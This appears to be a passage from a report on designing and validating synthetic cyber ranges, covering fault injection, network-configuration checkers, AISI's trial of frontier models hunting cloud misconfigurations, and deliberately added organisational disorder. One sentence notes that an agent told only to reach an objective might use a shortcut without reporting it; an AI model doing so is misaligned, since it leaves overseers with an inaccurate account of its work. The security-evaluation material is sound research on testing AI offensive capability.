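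The estimate is too optimistic if the inserted faults are easier to find than natural ones. This often happens when the same person writes the checks and chooses the faults, since someone who has just written a check for empty groups will think of emptying a group. Real projects are a better source of faults, such as the mistyped list, the router in Zero Energy and the 24 conflicts that Jiang and colleagues identified. The evaluator should also report the rate for each type of fault, because checks that catch 80% of faults overall could still miss every fault of one type.

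Fogel and colleagues simulated the failure of 199 connections at one university and 279 at the other, one at a time, to see which packets would no longer arrive. Switching off a range's machines one at a time would similarly show which ones can crash during a 40-hour run without breaking the attack chain.

### Models as checkers

A language-model agent can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of this on a separate copy of the institute's own research platform. The models had to assume that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. AISI tried three methods:

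| Method | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| A model read the platform's source code | It gave the most reports of serious flaws, but also the most noise |
| An agent attacked the platform on its own | It found the five-step misconfiguration |
| A security researcher worked with a model and approved each action | They also found the five-step misconfiguration |

Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design compromises, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked for. In some cases a second model filtered the reports, but AISI's engineers still had to check the findings.

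AISI doesn't say what share of the reports was wrong. It also couldn't measure how many flaws the models missed, since nobody knows how many the platform had. Repeating the test on a copy with 20 inserted faults would provide both figures.

Agents are still a cheap way to look for shortcuts in a range. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, and on Zero Energy the Astra models found the router fault that AISI had missed. A designer could give an agent a foothold and ask it to find any route that skips a planted step, because an agent asked only to reach the objective might use a shortcut without reporting it. If the agent finds no such route, one may still exist.

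A language model could also judge whether documents are plausible, as the last check in the table requires. AISI's test was about security flaws, so it offers only indirect evidence of how well this would work. But the test did produce false alarms, and a model that mistakes a deliberate compromise for a flaw could also mistake an old reference to Forth for a contradiction. Giving the model the firm's history should reduce such errors.

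Even a fairly accurate judge will produce mostly false alarms if contradictions are rare. Suppose the firm has 5,000 documents, ten of which contain a contradiction. A judge that detects 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 2% of sound documents would flag nine faulty documents and about 100 sound ones. Somebody would have to read all the flagged documents, or the generator would rewrite about 100 sound ones unnecessarily. A judge might also overlook dull, repetitive filler if a similar model wrote it.

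### When real networks are untidy

The main objection to all these checks is that real networks would fail them. Brown and colleagues write that Batfish always finds errors and inconsistencies in configurations that have evolved over several years. Engineers often leave these alone because fixing them takes time and might break something else. At one of the universities Fogel and colleagues studied, some departments had separate network identities for historical reasons, and their operators didn't want to disturb a working system.

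A range that passes every check could therefore be unusually hard to attack, because it would have no leftovers like Daniel Reyes's open account. The NCSC's Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

This is a good argument against enforcing perfect order, but not against checking. A designer can forbid contradictions that have no cause and then add disorder deliberately. The generator would first produce a firm in which nobody forgets anything or makes mistakes, so any failed check would reveal a bug. It would then add lapses and mistakes, recording each one. When the checks run again, every failure should match a recorded event. A failure that matches none is a contradiction the generator introduced by accident. The checks may also miss some of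 the recorded mistakes, so the added disorder doubles as inserted faults for testing the checks themselves.

The disorder should be the kind an organisation would tolerate. The firm might leave an old backup job in place for years, but three people who couldn't open their cost forms would complain the same morning. Brown and colleagues found that engineers were more willing to fix new errors immediately than old ones, so most of the disorder in a generated firm should be old.

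Deciding how much disorder to add is harder. Yang and colleagues adjusted 80 probabilities by hand until Csmith's programs looked right, which was enough for finding compiler bugs. A range meant to represent real companies needs measured rates, which the network studies don't provide. The two universities had 191 violations between them, and Beckett and colleagues found 120 across 152 cloud networks, but the studies tested different rules. Both covered routing and packet filtering, but not forgotten accounts or documents. Organisations could supply better figures without revealing their networks if they ran checks like the eight above and published only the number and age of the faults.

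Added disorder can also change the available attack paths. Suppose the firewall rule that still names Forth lets Forth's old address connect to the database, and the administrator later gives that address to a printer. An attacker who controlled the printer could then reach the database without going through the document server. After adding the disorder, the designer would have to search for attack paths again and either remove the shortcut or count it as a valid route.
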